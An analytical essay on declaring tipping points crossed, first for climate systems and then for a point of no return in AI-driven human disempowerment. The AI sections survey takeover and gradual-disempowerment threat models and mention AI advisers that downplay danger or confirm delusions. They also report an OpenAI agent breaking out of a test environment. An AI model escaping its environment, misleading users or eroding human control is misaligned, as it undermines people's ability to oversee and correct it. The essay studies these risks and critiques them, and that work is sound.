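The warming thresholds for ice sheets and reefs are far from precise. Kopp and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which scientists know that sustained warming above exactly 1.50°C would doom both. Great efforts to stop at 1.49°C would then make sense, perhaps even emergency measures such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The 2022 review, despite having 1.5°C in its title, found no special physical significance in that temperature. Governments chose the limits in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, largely because of evidence of economic harm and to protect vulnerable people.

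Many people mistake 1.5°C for a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which this confusion was common among participants in international climate negotiations. They also found many references to "the 1.5°C tipping point" in news reports and scientific papers. Elisabeth Gilmore, a co-author of the critique, said in Rutgers University's announcement of it that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse," but that many people seem to think cutting emissions is no longer worthwhile beyond 1.5°C.

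Uncertainty about where a threshold lies weakens the case for targeting one particular temperature, but not the case for limiting warming. The 2022 review put the AMOC's threshold between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere in that range, each further tenth of a degree within it would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it, so every tenth would be worth avoiding and no single temperature would stand out as a target.

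According to Kopp and colleagues, James Hansen told a regulator that "even the emissions from one Iowa coal plant" could push ice sheets past a tipping point. Such a plant might emit 6 million tonnes of CO₂ a year for 50 years, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.00014°C. If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere in the 2022 range of 0.8 to 3°C, the chance that this plant's emissions would push warming past it would be about one in 16,000. Hansen's statement was true, but a listener would probably have imagined a much larger chance. The risk still matters, because Greenland's ice could raise the sea by seven metres and there are thousands of coal plants.

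Kopp and Lenton agree more on this than their dispute suggests. *Climate tipping points* (2020), a summary of a commentary that Lenton and others published in *Nature*, criticises politicians, economists and even some scientists for assuming that tipping points are improbable. This argument about risk doesn't need a precise threshold.

They disagree more about whether tipping points call for policies of their own. According to Global Tipping Points, governments might assume that speeding up their existing efforts is enough, when they need fundamentally different approaches, including new ways to deal with the impacts. Kopp and colleagues ask advocates to name an action that someone would take if, and only if, they knew a tipping point was about to be crossed. Some coastal planners already allow for the collapse of an ice sheet without any special policy on tipping points. Kopp and colleagues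 say that for most other systems, the only proposals beyond faster emission cuts are forms of geoengineering.

The Subpolar Gyre may be an exception. North-western Europe is preparing for a warmer climate, but the gyre's collapse would bring colder, stormier winters. A government that knew a collapse was coming would invest differently in heating, power grids and crops. Knowing about a tipping point is most useful to planners when it changes the direction of the climate shift they should prepare for, and not only its size.

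#### When the predicted catastrophe does not appear

Kopp told Grist that if people believe 1.5°C is a tipping point and then "nothing happened", scientists could lose credibility even though the dangers of climate change are real. His paper cites research on this "false alarm effect" in tornado and other weather warnings. The comparison is imperfect because people receive many weather warnings and can check each one within hours, while a declaration about an ice sheet may go unchecked for centuries. A false declaration might do little to reduce trust in scientists for a long time.

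Climate science has had apparent false alarms, including the 2007 suggestion that Arctic sea ice had passed a tipping point and the IPCC's 2018 projection for reefs at 1.2°C. It isn't clear that either reduced trust in scientists. Long-term warming will probably reach 1.5°C within a decade, and pollsters could test whether apparent false alarms reduce trust by asking people beforehand what they expect to happen and measuring their trust in scientists before and after.

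### What the experiments found

A 2006 editorial in *Nature* warned that the phrase "tipping point" could encourage fatalism, not long after climate scientists began using it. Drawing on political science, Kopp and colleagues argue that fear attracts attention online, but people tend to act on threats that seem certain, nearby and imminent. Democracies often change policy after a visible crisis, as New York did when it spent heavily on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

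Kopp and colleagues say tipping points usually lack a visible crisis. This fits ice sheets better than reefs, since the reef declaration came soon after a bleaching event that had a start date, an end date and striking photographs.

Supporters of the term expect it to correct a different error, complacency. In 2008, Lenton and colleagues worried that smooth projections of climate change could lull society "into a false sense of security". If they were right, people who learn about tipping points should become more concerned.

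The most direct test of both expectations is an online experiment that Formanski and colleagues ran in German in 2020 and published in 2022. They analysed answers from 381 people in four groups. One group read that high emissions would cause continuous change and saw a graph of temperature rising in a straight line. Another read that warming would pass tipping points and cause abrupt change, and saw a curve that grew steeper. The third read only a general text on climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

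The tipping-point message led readers to see abrupt climate shifts as more likely. They rated the likelihood at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 among those who had read about steady change. But the groups did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risk was, how controllable they thought the consequences were, or how much they believed people could do about it. For perceived risk, the data were about 80 times more likely if the message made no difference than if it did. People who saw either graph were willing to give about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group than people who had read nothing.

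The result counts against both the hope that hearing about tipping points alarms people into action and the fear that it causes despair. But the participants were mostly highly educated women who were already very worried, which left little room for concern to rise. The message was also abstract and didn't mention any ice sheet or forest. It described what would happen if emissions stayed high, so readers could still think the tipping points were avoidable.

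Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, used longer texts and a broader sample of 851 Norwegians. Half read about tipping points and half about climate change in general. On a five-point scale, average concern rose by 0.09 points in the first group and did not change in the second. They report an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which they call very small, but about half of that gap existed before anyone had read the texts. Allowing for this leaves 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about tipping points would be more concerned than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time. The largest shift was among people who were already concerned.

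The Norwegian study may be more informative about what people think the term means. Only 13% of participants could give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point. Of the 153 who answered the open question, 46 mentioned irreversibility, often as a "point of no return", while 8 mentioned disproportionate change and 4 mentioned more than one stable state. So when scientists say that a system has crossed its tipping point, the better-informed part of the public is likely to think it is permanently lost, although the IPCC's definition does not require the change to be irreversible.

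Kopp and colleagues rely partly on a British survey. In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,773 adults how effectively humanity would respond. For climate change in general, 28.8% expected a fairly to extremely effective response, but only 20.0% did for tipping points. The share who expected an ineffective response rose by only 3 percentage points, from 46.1% to 49.2%, while the share who said they didn't know rose by 5. Much of the difference may reflect unfamiliarity rather than discouragement, since a quarter of the sample had heard of none of the ten tipping points on Bellamy's list. The same people answered both questions, so the survey cannot show that hearing about tipping points makes anyone more pessimistic. Majorities supported all six responses Bellamy asked about, from 56% for reflecting sunlight to 83% for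 using energy more efficiently.

#### Larger trials of alarming messages

Much larger experiments have tested alarming climate messages that were not specifically about tipping points. Nearly 250 researchers tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Some of those researchers wrote in Scientific American that "doom and gloom" messages made people much more likely to share climate information but had no effect on their beliefs or support for policies. This is consistent with Kopp and colleagues' view that it is easier to get people's attention through fear than to get them to act.

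Most short messages have little effect, so a tipping-point message that achieves almost nothing is not far from the average, and its weakness doesn't show that frightening messages are unusually weak. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, a study of Americans, six messages shifted several attitudes, but by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

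#### Telling people that it has already happened

No published experiment seems to have tested the message most relevant to declarations, that a climate system has already passed its tipping point. Warnings with a deadline are the closest climate example. In an American experiment with more than 1,000 participants, they increased both perceived threat and support for making climate change a government priority. But a deadline leaves time to act, and people may take a declaration to mean that time has run out.

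The closest test of telling people it is "too late" comes from the pandemic. In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, about 850 people read a fatalistic message, an optimistic one or none. People who felt fatalistic about the virus were far less willing to support measures against it, with a correlation of −0.78. But reading a single fatalistic message had no effect on support, while reading an optimistic one raised it by 0.21 standard deviations. If the same holds for the climate, fears that one declaration will demoralise the public are exaggerated, and scientists have more to gain from explaining what people can still save.

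That assumption may well not hold, because a new virus in 2020 and a dying reef are very different threats, and repeated headlines might have an effect that a single message cannot. A planned trial of 10,000 Americans, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, includes a follow-up survey, so it could show whether any effect lasts.

### Whether a declaration is true and whether it helps

People in this dispute often conflate whether reefs have crossed a tipping point with whether saying so helps. The first question depends on temperatures, coral and feedbacks, and the second on how people respond. An experiment showing that the declaration doubled donations, for example, would not be evidence that reefs had crossed a tipping point.

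Lenton's reply to Grist addresses both truth and usefulness. He says that tipping points are real and that, in his experience, the framing helps people understand the risks. Kopp and colleagues say explicitly that they judge the framing by its consequences for both knowledge and action. But their strongest evidence, such as the NASA simulations, concerns the science, and their evidence about audiences is thin. They acknowledge this by presenting several of their claims, including those about fear and credibility, as hypotheses for others to test.

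Scientists have good reason to consider the likely effect on audiences when they choose between accurate wordings or decide whether to begin with what people can still save. That effect should not influence whether they declare a tipping point crossed. If they declared a crossing to jolt the public, or withheld a well-supported finding for fear of causing despair, nobody could treat their next declaration as evidence.

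### Declaring too early and declaring too late

Scientists who have to decide before they can be sure risk two errors. Let p be the probability that a declaration is true, E the harm of making it if it is false, and L the harm of staying silent if it is true. Declaring does less expected harm than silence when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × E, or

p > E / (E + L).

| Harm of wrongly staying silent, relative to a false declaration | Lowest probability that justifies declaring |
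|---|---|
| 19 times as great | 5% |
| 4 times as great | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One-ninth as great | 90% |

If scientists warn that a system may have passed its threshold and are wrong, they lose some credibility, and governments may cut emissions or strengthen sea walls sooner than necessary. If they stay silent and the danger is real, people may miss the period in which cooling could still have saved the system. A low probability can therefore justify a warning. The illustrative figure of about 5% for the Subpolar Gyre justifies one only if wrongly staying silent is at least 19 times as harmful as a false warning.

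L is the harm that a warning would have prevented, which is usually much less than the total harm of a collapse. If the warning changes nobody's behaviour, L is zero no matter how bad the collapse is. The experiments suggest that one more message to the general public prevents very little. A warning to the people who design power grids or flood defences could prevent much more, though no experiment described here tested this.

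Late recognition also does more harm in some systems than in others. Kopp and colleagues point out that a sea-level rise of several metres does far less damage over many centuries than over one or two, because people have time to adapt. Recognising an ice sheet's collapse ten years late would hardly affect that adaptation, although the delay could allow more warming. A collapse of the gyre, by contrast, could be complete within those ten years.

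The balance changes when scientists declare that a system is lost. If they are wrong, governments may stop trying to bring temperatures back down, and donors may stop protecting reefs that could have survived. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox showed that a system can recover from a short overshoot, so a premature declaration could help cause the loss. If the system is lost, silence mainly wastes money on rescue and delays preparation. Where a false declaration would do nine times as much harm as silence about a real loss, scientists should be at least 90% sure before making one. The estimates of 85 to 93% for reefs don't meet this standard, because they are for whether warming has passed the threshold, and the probability that the loss can no longer be avoided must be lower.

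Statistical signs that a system is losing stability could support a warning, but not a statement that the system has tipped. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses other explanations for these signs. In July 2026, Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren corrected their article *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*, withdrawing a criticism of another team. According to the correction, both teams agree that such signs can appear, and cause false alarms, even when a system's stable state merely shifts in step with the forcing.

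Too much caution can also do harm, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025) raises this concern in its title. In 2007, the IPCC left the full effects of faster ice flow out of its sea-level projections because too little published research existed to estimate them. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that seeking agreement could hide the more extreme possibilities from governments. Oppenheimer later helped write the critique of tipping points. His two positions are consistent because both times he wanted governments to hear about dangerous outcomes and how little anyone knew about their likelihood.

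"Has crossed its tipping point" can be a warning or a statement that a system is lost. On these figures, the warning might need a probability of 5% and the statement 90%. Scientists can avoid the ambiguity by saying which they mean and giving the probability. For the gyre, they might say, "There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that warming has already passed the level at which this current collapses, and we don't know whether cooling would bring it back."

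## What a point of no return in human disempowerment by AI would be

Climate scientists and journalists use "point of no return" loosely, for anything from a passed threshold to a certain loss. In writing about AI, the phrase means, more strictly, the time after which nothing people could realistically do would avert an outcome. That outcome is usually disempowerment, in which humans lose effective influence over their collective future. A point of no return therefore corresponds to committed loss, the fourth sense of "crossed", and likewise depends on a judgement about what people are able and willing to do.

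### Too late before anything visible happens

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out the idea in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He was writing for people who planned careers in reducing the risks of AI. A career that takes ten years to pay off is no use if it is too late to change anything after five, so the date that matters to them is the day they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He gives three examples in which that day comes before AI has any political power:

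- A developer keeps a superhuman AI agent confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals will soon build and release their own.
- Less capable AI has spread through the economy and is improving faster than the methods for keeping it safe. It makes so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

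In the first example, people still run every government and company, and AI might need years to take over. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point with a comparison to climate change. Ord says that because the effects of warming arrive so late, people should focus on the time when they can still act rather than on when the damage appears.

The second and third examples depend on predictions about politics. A slowdown remains physically possible in both, and a shift in public opinion could make it politically possible again. Kokotajlo's definition also concerns the influence of a particular group. He mentions that the people working to reduce AI risk might "fall apart as a community", which would end their influence but not that of governments. For humanity as a whole, the point of no return comes only when nobody could realistically change the outcome.

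Many forecasters had used a sharp acceleration in economic growth to date the arrival of transformative AI. In a companion post, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come well before or well after that acceleration, and would probably come before it. He stood by this claim when he later reviewed the post.

He also allows that influence might fade over several years, which would leave no natural date for the point of no return. Suppose the best available effort would have a 60% chance of preventing disempowerment if it began today, and each year of delay reduces that chance by a fifth. The chance falls to 10% after eight years and to about 1% after eighteen. Two people who agreed on these figures could still place the point of no return ten years apart if one set the lowest realistic chance at 10% and the other at 1%.

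### What people would lose, and for how long

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, largely follows this definition and asks whether AI could cause such a catastrophe by permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. He includes cases where many AI systems do this together, pointing out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. He is concerned only with disempowerment that people did not choose, and allows that an informed, deliberate decision to share power with AI might be the right one.

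In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good daily lives, for instance because they can't get food or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. A rich and comfortable population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Humanity under a human dictator would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

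None of these losses has to be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover of decisions is not enough. They also separate how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it. In Kokotajlo's first example, people have a lot of influence now but terrible prospects of keeping it. A country that had just handed its tax system to AI, but could take it back next year, would have little influence over the system now but good prospects of regaining it.

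Other researchers call much the same danger "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the debate about that term as "both diverse and divided", so a claim that people have lost control of AI would need as much explanation as a claim that reefs have tipped.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Carlsmith's scenario requires AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any such attempt. Their argument has five steps:

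1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work would not last long.
2. AI that does almost every job better than people removes this need.
3. The economy, culture and the state then drift away from human interests. People lose their wages and their role in economic decisions, AI produces most of what they read and watch, and governments have less reason to represent citizens whose work they don't need.
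4. These changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a culture that AI produces can make handing over more power seem sensible.
5. Eventually people can no longer correct the drift, and are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The fifth step is the point of no return. The first four don't necessarily lead to it, because a society can drift a long way and still be able to turn back.

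#### Owners, consumers and rulers

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects to most of these steps in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would lose their wages, but expects some of them to keep owning companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to these owners, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

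Defenders of the argument reply that the state enforces both ownership and taxation, and it is one of the institutions that may be drifting. Property already depends on the state, but workers who lose their savings can still earn a living. People who live entirely on investments would have no income if they lost them.

Formal rights can also outlive real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Critics of this comparison point out that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, against much resistance. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power being lost without anyone noticing, although it is still a good example of authority that became empty.

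Davidson argues that people with money will decide what culture AI produces, since producers have to please them. Davidson also argues that people whom AI manipulates will visibly do badly, lose status and attract few imitators. This reasoning assumes that people's wants are largely independent of the culture they consume. If AI writes most of what they read, it also influences what they want to buy.

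The argument is weakest for the people at the top. Davidson estimates that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, meaning that AI reliably pursues the goals they intend, these people can ask a truthful AI adviser whether they are about to lose control. They are also few enough to make a deal. Davidson therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among humans, and guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

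Defenders answer that a leader might knowingly accept a deal in which he stays rich and powerful for a century and then AI takes over what he controls. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because those who refuse fall behind in the meantime. An AI system that serves a ministry might also be more loyal to the ministry than to the minister.

These replies make total disempowerment conceivable, but concentrated power looks more likely, because a small group with good information has the motive and the means to keep control.

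If a few people held power, nearly everyone else would still have no influence. Humanity would not be disenfranchised by Bales's definition, but most people might have passed their own point of no return.

#### Help from AI itself

If AI serves its users, it could help them notice the drift and resist it. One participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people, would solve this problem. But that would work only if people wanted to correct it. A company that shuts down its AI to fix a fault may lose business to one that never does, and people who have grown attached to an AI system may think it wrong to switch it off.

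Davidson describes a similar difficulty in his best case for the argument, which he found more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and slightly misaligned AI that doesn't seek power turns out to be profitable. People adopt beliefs that justify using it, and most prefer AI advisers that play down the long-term danger. People can still buy truthful advisers, but fewer and fewer want to.

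Good advice can also create dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser, and measures disempowerment as

what the person could have attained with no adviser − what they can expect to attain with it.

Both quantities are measured against the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, people can become less able to achieve their goals without relying on the adviser's messages, even if those goals never change. Suppose someone could have attained 10 alone and attains 14 with advice, but could now attain only 6 without it. The measure is −4, which means the person is better off with the adviser. But losing the adviser would lower what they attain by 8, twice what they gained from the advice.

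#### Resistance and delay

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the fourth step, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include feedbacks that worsen the drift but leave out those that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and people's dislike of pressure. The sum used for Greenland's melting ice shows why the slowing feedbacks matter. If each unit of lost influence causes another 1.1 units, the loss grows without limit. If resistance wins back 0.3 of those units, each unit causes only 0.8 more, and the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the initial loss.

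Nobody has measured either number. Jedlička also lists attachment to AI and lock-in among the social forces, and these could strengthen the drift. His critique is a good reason to expect AI's effects to branch or reverse, but not to expect resistance to overcome the drift.

Carlsmith gives examples of societies successfully resisting technologies. Nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries like the US, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Even if power-seeking AI had caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, he estimated a 40% chance that it would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone. He expects correction to be harder if AI improves very quickly or if cautious developers lose out to reckless ones.

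Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, warns that people might cede authority before they detect the small losses of control that led them to do so. Slow change helps only if people come to understand the problem while they can still act on it.

### A firm, a state and a society

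Three invented cases illustrate how far dependence can go without becoming irreversible. In each, the forcing is the pressure to hand decisions to AI because it is inexpensive and rivals use it.

| Case | Estimate exceeded | Threshold exceeded | Change under way | Loss committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that can't operate without AI | Yes, by its own emergency plan | Yes | Yes, if losing staff leads to more use of AI | No |
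| A state whose defence depends on AI | No accepted estimate | Yes, for withdrawing alone | Yes, if rivals keep automating in response | Only if no safe way back is realistic |
| A society whose officials would never order a shutdown | No accepted estimate | Probably | Yes, if AI increasingly shapes what officials want | Yes, if "never" is true |

#### The firm

An insurer uses AI to handle all its claims. Its emergency plan requires 60 people who can process claims by hand, but only 12 remain, and a drill shows that the firm can't operate without AI. The change reinforces itself, because so few experienced people are left to train recruits that managers give still more work to AI.

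The firm can still recover. If each experienced person can train three recruits a year, the 12 become 48 after one year and 192 after two. The obstacle is cost. Suppose manual processing costs £10 million a year and rebuilding the department would add £2 million a year. The firm switched to AI when AI became cheaper than £10 million a year, but it will switch back only if AI costs more than £12 million, which is a form of hysteresis.

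If the firm fails, its customers can go to another insurer. Recovery would be much harder if every insurer had dismissed its staff, because there would be nobody experienced to hire. Even then, people could relearn the work from records and retired employees. Such dependence would leave human influence over civilisation largely intact.

#### The state

Suppose a country relies on AI to detect and intercept missiles within seconds, which human crews are too slow to do, and its neighbours have similar systems. Rebuilding a defence under human control would take five years, and switching off the AI in the meantime would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 5% a year. The chance of at least one attack over the five years would rise from about 5% to 23%, an increase few governments would accept.

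The country has other ways to reverse course. It could keep the AI running while it builds the alternative, which would cost money but leave it less exposed. Or it could agree with its neighbours that they will all slow their systems down together. Reversal is hard, and perhaps impossible for one country acting alone, but it isn't impossible for all of them together. Anyone declaring that the country had passed a point of no return would have to explain why neither route was realistic.

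#### The society

In the third case, officials have the legal authority to shut down the AI systems that run the economy, and the systems would obey, but no official would give the order. Carlsmith identifies the problem this raises for Ord's definition: a future can be "open" to people in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to someone who will never do it. This society has lost none of its potential if potential includes everything people could choose, but it may have lost almost all of it if potential depends on what they might realistically choose.

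The answer depends on why the officials would refuse. If they think the systems work well, but would shut them down if they began to harm people, humans still have influence. But the officials may be unwilling to give the order whatever happened, because AI supplies their information and has shaped their idea of a good outcome. Their authority would then be only formal. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this situation when they say that effective influence can disappear while formal authority persists.

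Even the second kind of refusal might not last. If there is a 2% chance each year that officials willing to give a shutdown order take office, there is a 64% chance that this happens within 50 years. But the shutdown system has to survive until then. If there is also a 5% chance each year that it stops working or a new law abolishes it, the chance that anyone ever uses it is about 29%. Maintaining the system would therefore matter even while every official in office refused to use it.

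## How could anyone declare that point passed?

Declarations about climate tipping points rest on five kinds of evidence: warming above an estimated threshold, a change that amplifies itself, a failed reversal (so far only in models), a simulation in which the loss is already committed, and the judgement of an expert body. Researchers have rough equivalents of most of these for AI, but no tested theory links their measurements to irreversible disempowerment, and they have no past cases to learn from. Their one advantage is that people can try small reversals, such as having a tax office work without AI for a month. Nobody can cool the planet for a month to see whether an ice sheet recovers.

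### Discovered thresholds and chosen limits

Scientists had estimated a threshold of 1.2°C for reefs before they announced that warming had passed it. An AI equivalent needs something to measure and a value beyond which people could not recover their influence. Many measures are available, such as the share of work hours that AI assists. A study by the St. Louis Fed, or a similar one chosen by an expert panel, will settle the forecasting question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* Experts expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. But nobody knows whether the critical share is 30% or 90%, or whether there is one.

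Adoption figures are also a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who has AI write all their code is not necessarily disempowered. Many people would see this as AI doing valuable work for the programmer.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two RAND researchers, come closer to a threshold in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They measure influence by who can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whatever everyone else wants, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. If nine officials decide by majority vote, any five of them form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. As AI systems take over the seats one by one, the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls to 56, 21, 6, 1 and, at the fifth seat,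 zero, when people can no longer decide anything without an AI vote.

That is a threshold for influence but not for irreversibility, because a parliament might still be able to take the seats back. The RAND model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything, a description that would also fit a human dictator. Moon and Boudreaux note that this kind of erosion has no widely accepted measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Kulveit and colleagues, who made the gradual disempowerment argument, list finding the critical thresholds among their research priorities.

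On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

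If companies agreed on a limit of 5 and a model scored below it, at 4.9, on the same text, everyone would know that it had passed the limit, but not whether people had lost control. Passing the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C likewise doesn't show that an ice sheet has tipped. People could also lose control without any model reaching the limit, by handing courts, taxes and defence to less capable systems.

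Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman says the limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". The true threshold for losing control of AI probably does move, because better supervision lets people control more capable systems, whereas more confidence would not raise the temperature at which Greenland's ice sheet collapses.

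The proposal has one connection to such a threshold. Constantin reports that its first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which researchers could test. But the proposal includes no figure for that limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair complaint if the proposal is judged as a rule, but a shared measure would still make a rule easier to write.

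### Dependence that feeds itself

The second route requires evidence that dependence on AI is causing more dependence. The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

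A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the team mainly looked for conversations that could have these effects. The most common severe problem, which could involve Claude confirming a delusion, for example, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The team found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

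The study also found evidence of part of a possible feedback loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If companies train models on such ratings, the models could become more disempowering and earn still higher ratings. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the share with this potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. To establish a feedback loop, researchers would have to show that training on the ratings caused the rise.

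Even if such a feedback were proven, it would concern individuals, who can be misled while their society stays in control. Sharma and colleagues' definition also leaves out most lost skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered. That is reasonable for studying daily life, but whether people could manage without AI later may depend on skills they no longer need.

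*I started with a workplace question* describes a survey that did include questions about skills. Daily users of AI reported deferring to its answers the most and having the most difficulty doing tasks on their own. A single survey cannot show whether AI use caused the difficulty or whether people who already found the tasks hard used AI more.

A better measure for institutions would be the share of deliberately planted faulty AI decisions that human reviewers catch, which *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes as a test for rubber-stamping. If reviewers caught 90% of the faults one year and 60% the next, their supervision would be getting worse. To call the decline self-amplifying, researchers would also have to show that it was faster than the growth in AI use could explain. A commenter on the post adds that the test misses some failures, since an institution may detect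 a fault and still not act on it for fear of liability.

### A month without AI

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The most direct way is to try it. Suppose a benefits office switches off its AI for one month every year. In the first year, staff get back to 80% of their normal output within two weeks. In the second year, it takes them four weeks, and in the third, they don't reach 80% before the month ends. Climate scientists treat a similar slowing of recovery after weather disturbances as an early-warning signal, but the office can create the disturbance itself.

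An office that failed the month-long test might recover after a year of recruiting and training, so its failure would not show that it had passed a point of no return. Nor would one office's success show that a whole country could go back, because the office would still have suppliers, banks and phone companies that use AI, and it could hire experienced people from elsewhere. Ten offices might pass when tested separately but fail when tested together because they all counted on the same few hundred retired caseworkers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's resilience to having many different parts that do not all fail for the same reason. Some of the tests should therefore involve many institutions at once.

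The most important systems are also the most dangerous to switch off. A government would not disable its missile defences for a month, and a hospital could reasonably refuse to risk patients' lives. They could instead test one department at a time, or have people work alongside the AI without seeing its answers. These partial tests would give weaker evidence about the systems where dependence matters most.

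Governments and companies have already stopped some AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a test environment. These cases are evidence that people can still halt particular systems. They provide little evidence about dependence on AI, because people could keep using other models in the meantime.

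### Models with no past to match

Ice-sheet modellers can check their simulations against Pine Island Glacier's retreat since the 1940s, but researchers have no comparable record for checking a simulation of humanity losing its influence. They could test parts of the simulation, such as how quickly skills disappear after a firm automates, but they would still have to guess how the parts interact across a whole society.

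A model can still show which assumptions lead to permanent loss. One of the most important is how AI development responds to society. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which he considers highly unlikely. A simulation that holds progress on a fixed course is like an ice-sheet simulation that holds today's climate constant. It can show what would happen if nobody changed that course, but it can't show whether people would be able to change it.

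### The people who would have to judge

That leaves expert judgement. The IPCC can base its judgements about the climate on shared measurements and definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control of AI. It criticises a proposed US framework for leaving a government centre to develop these methods later with the companies the centre would measure. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, already review some companies' safety claims. Their reviews mostly concern how particular models behave, so they could miss a society becoming irreversibly dependent on models that behave well.

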